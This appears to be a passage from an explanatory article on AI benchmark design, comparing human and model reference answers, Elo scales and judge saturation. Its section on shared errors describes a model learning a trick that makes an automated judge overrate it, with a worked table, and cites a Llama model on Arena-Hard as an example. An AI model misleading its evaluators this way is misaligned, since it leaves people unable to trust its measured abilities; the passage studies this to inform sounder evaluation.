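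A fixed human reference saturates for the same reason as a fixed model. If wins plus ties are treated as a rough win rate, the rise from 47.6% to 74% is a gain of 1.14 units of strength. Another gain of that size would take the best model to 90%, and a third would take it to nearly 97%, where each task provides about 13% of the maximum information. A 45-point Elo difference corresponds to a win-rate gap of about 6 percentage points when the better model scores 50%, but less than 3 when it scores 90%. An Elo scale has no such ceiling, because evaluators can keep comparing models with opponents of similar strength.

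Human work has two advantages as a reference. Because it comes from many people, whose ability varies from task to task, some tasks should remain informative after models have overtaken the average professional. The score also remains meaningful after it stops separating the best models. A score of 95% against experienced professionals would be important even if six models had reached it, whereas the same score against an old chatbot is of little interest.

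A reference produced by human professionals is harder to renew than one produced by a model. A developer can replace an outdated model with a newer one in an afternoon, but can't hire people who are as far above today's professionals as today's models are above those of 2023. Once models do better work than the graders can, the graders may also struggle to tell which of two excellent pieces is better. Appearance may already influence their judgments. Gizmodo reports that Claude was especially strong on document formatting and slide layout, which matter in professional work but are easier to judge at a glance than whether the analysis is right.

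### Errors that every reference shares

None of these remedies helps if a model has learned to mislead the judge. Suppose a trick in a model's answers makes the judge overrate the model by 2 units of strength. The table shows the model's scores against each of three references, with and without the trick.

| Reference's strength relative to the model | Win rate without the trick | Win rate with the trick |
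|---|---|---|
| 1 unit weaker | 73% | 95% |
| Equal | 50% | 88% |
| 1 unit stronger | 27% | 73% |

The estimated strength is 2 units too high in every row, so averaging the three references does not reduce the error. Linking an old scale to a new one transfers the error unchanged. In an all-pairs tournament, the model gains the same advantage over every honest opponent, and a Swiss-style tournament would pair it with stronger and stronger models as long as it kept winning. The pilot does not reveal the error either, because it calculates the informative share from the same judge's verdicts.

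The Llama model that matched o3 on Arena-Hard had an advantage of this kind. Judges can also be wrong without anyone trying to mislead them. Even the all-pairs rankings by Don-Yehiya and colleagues agreed only loosely with human votes.
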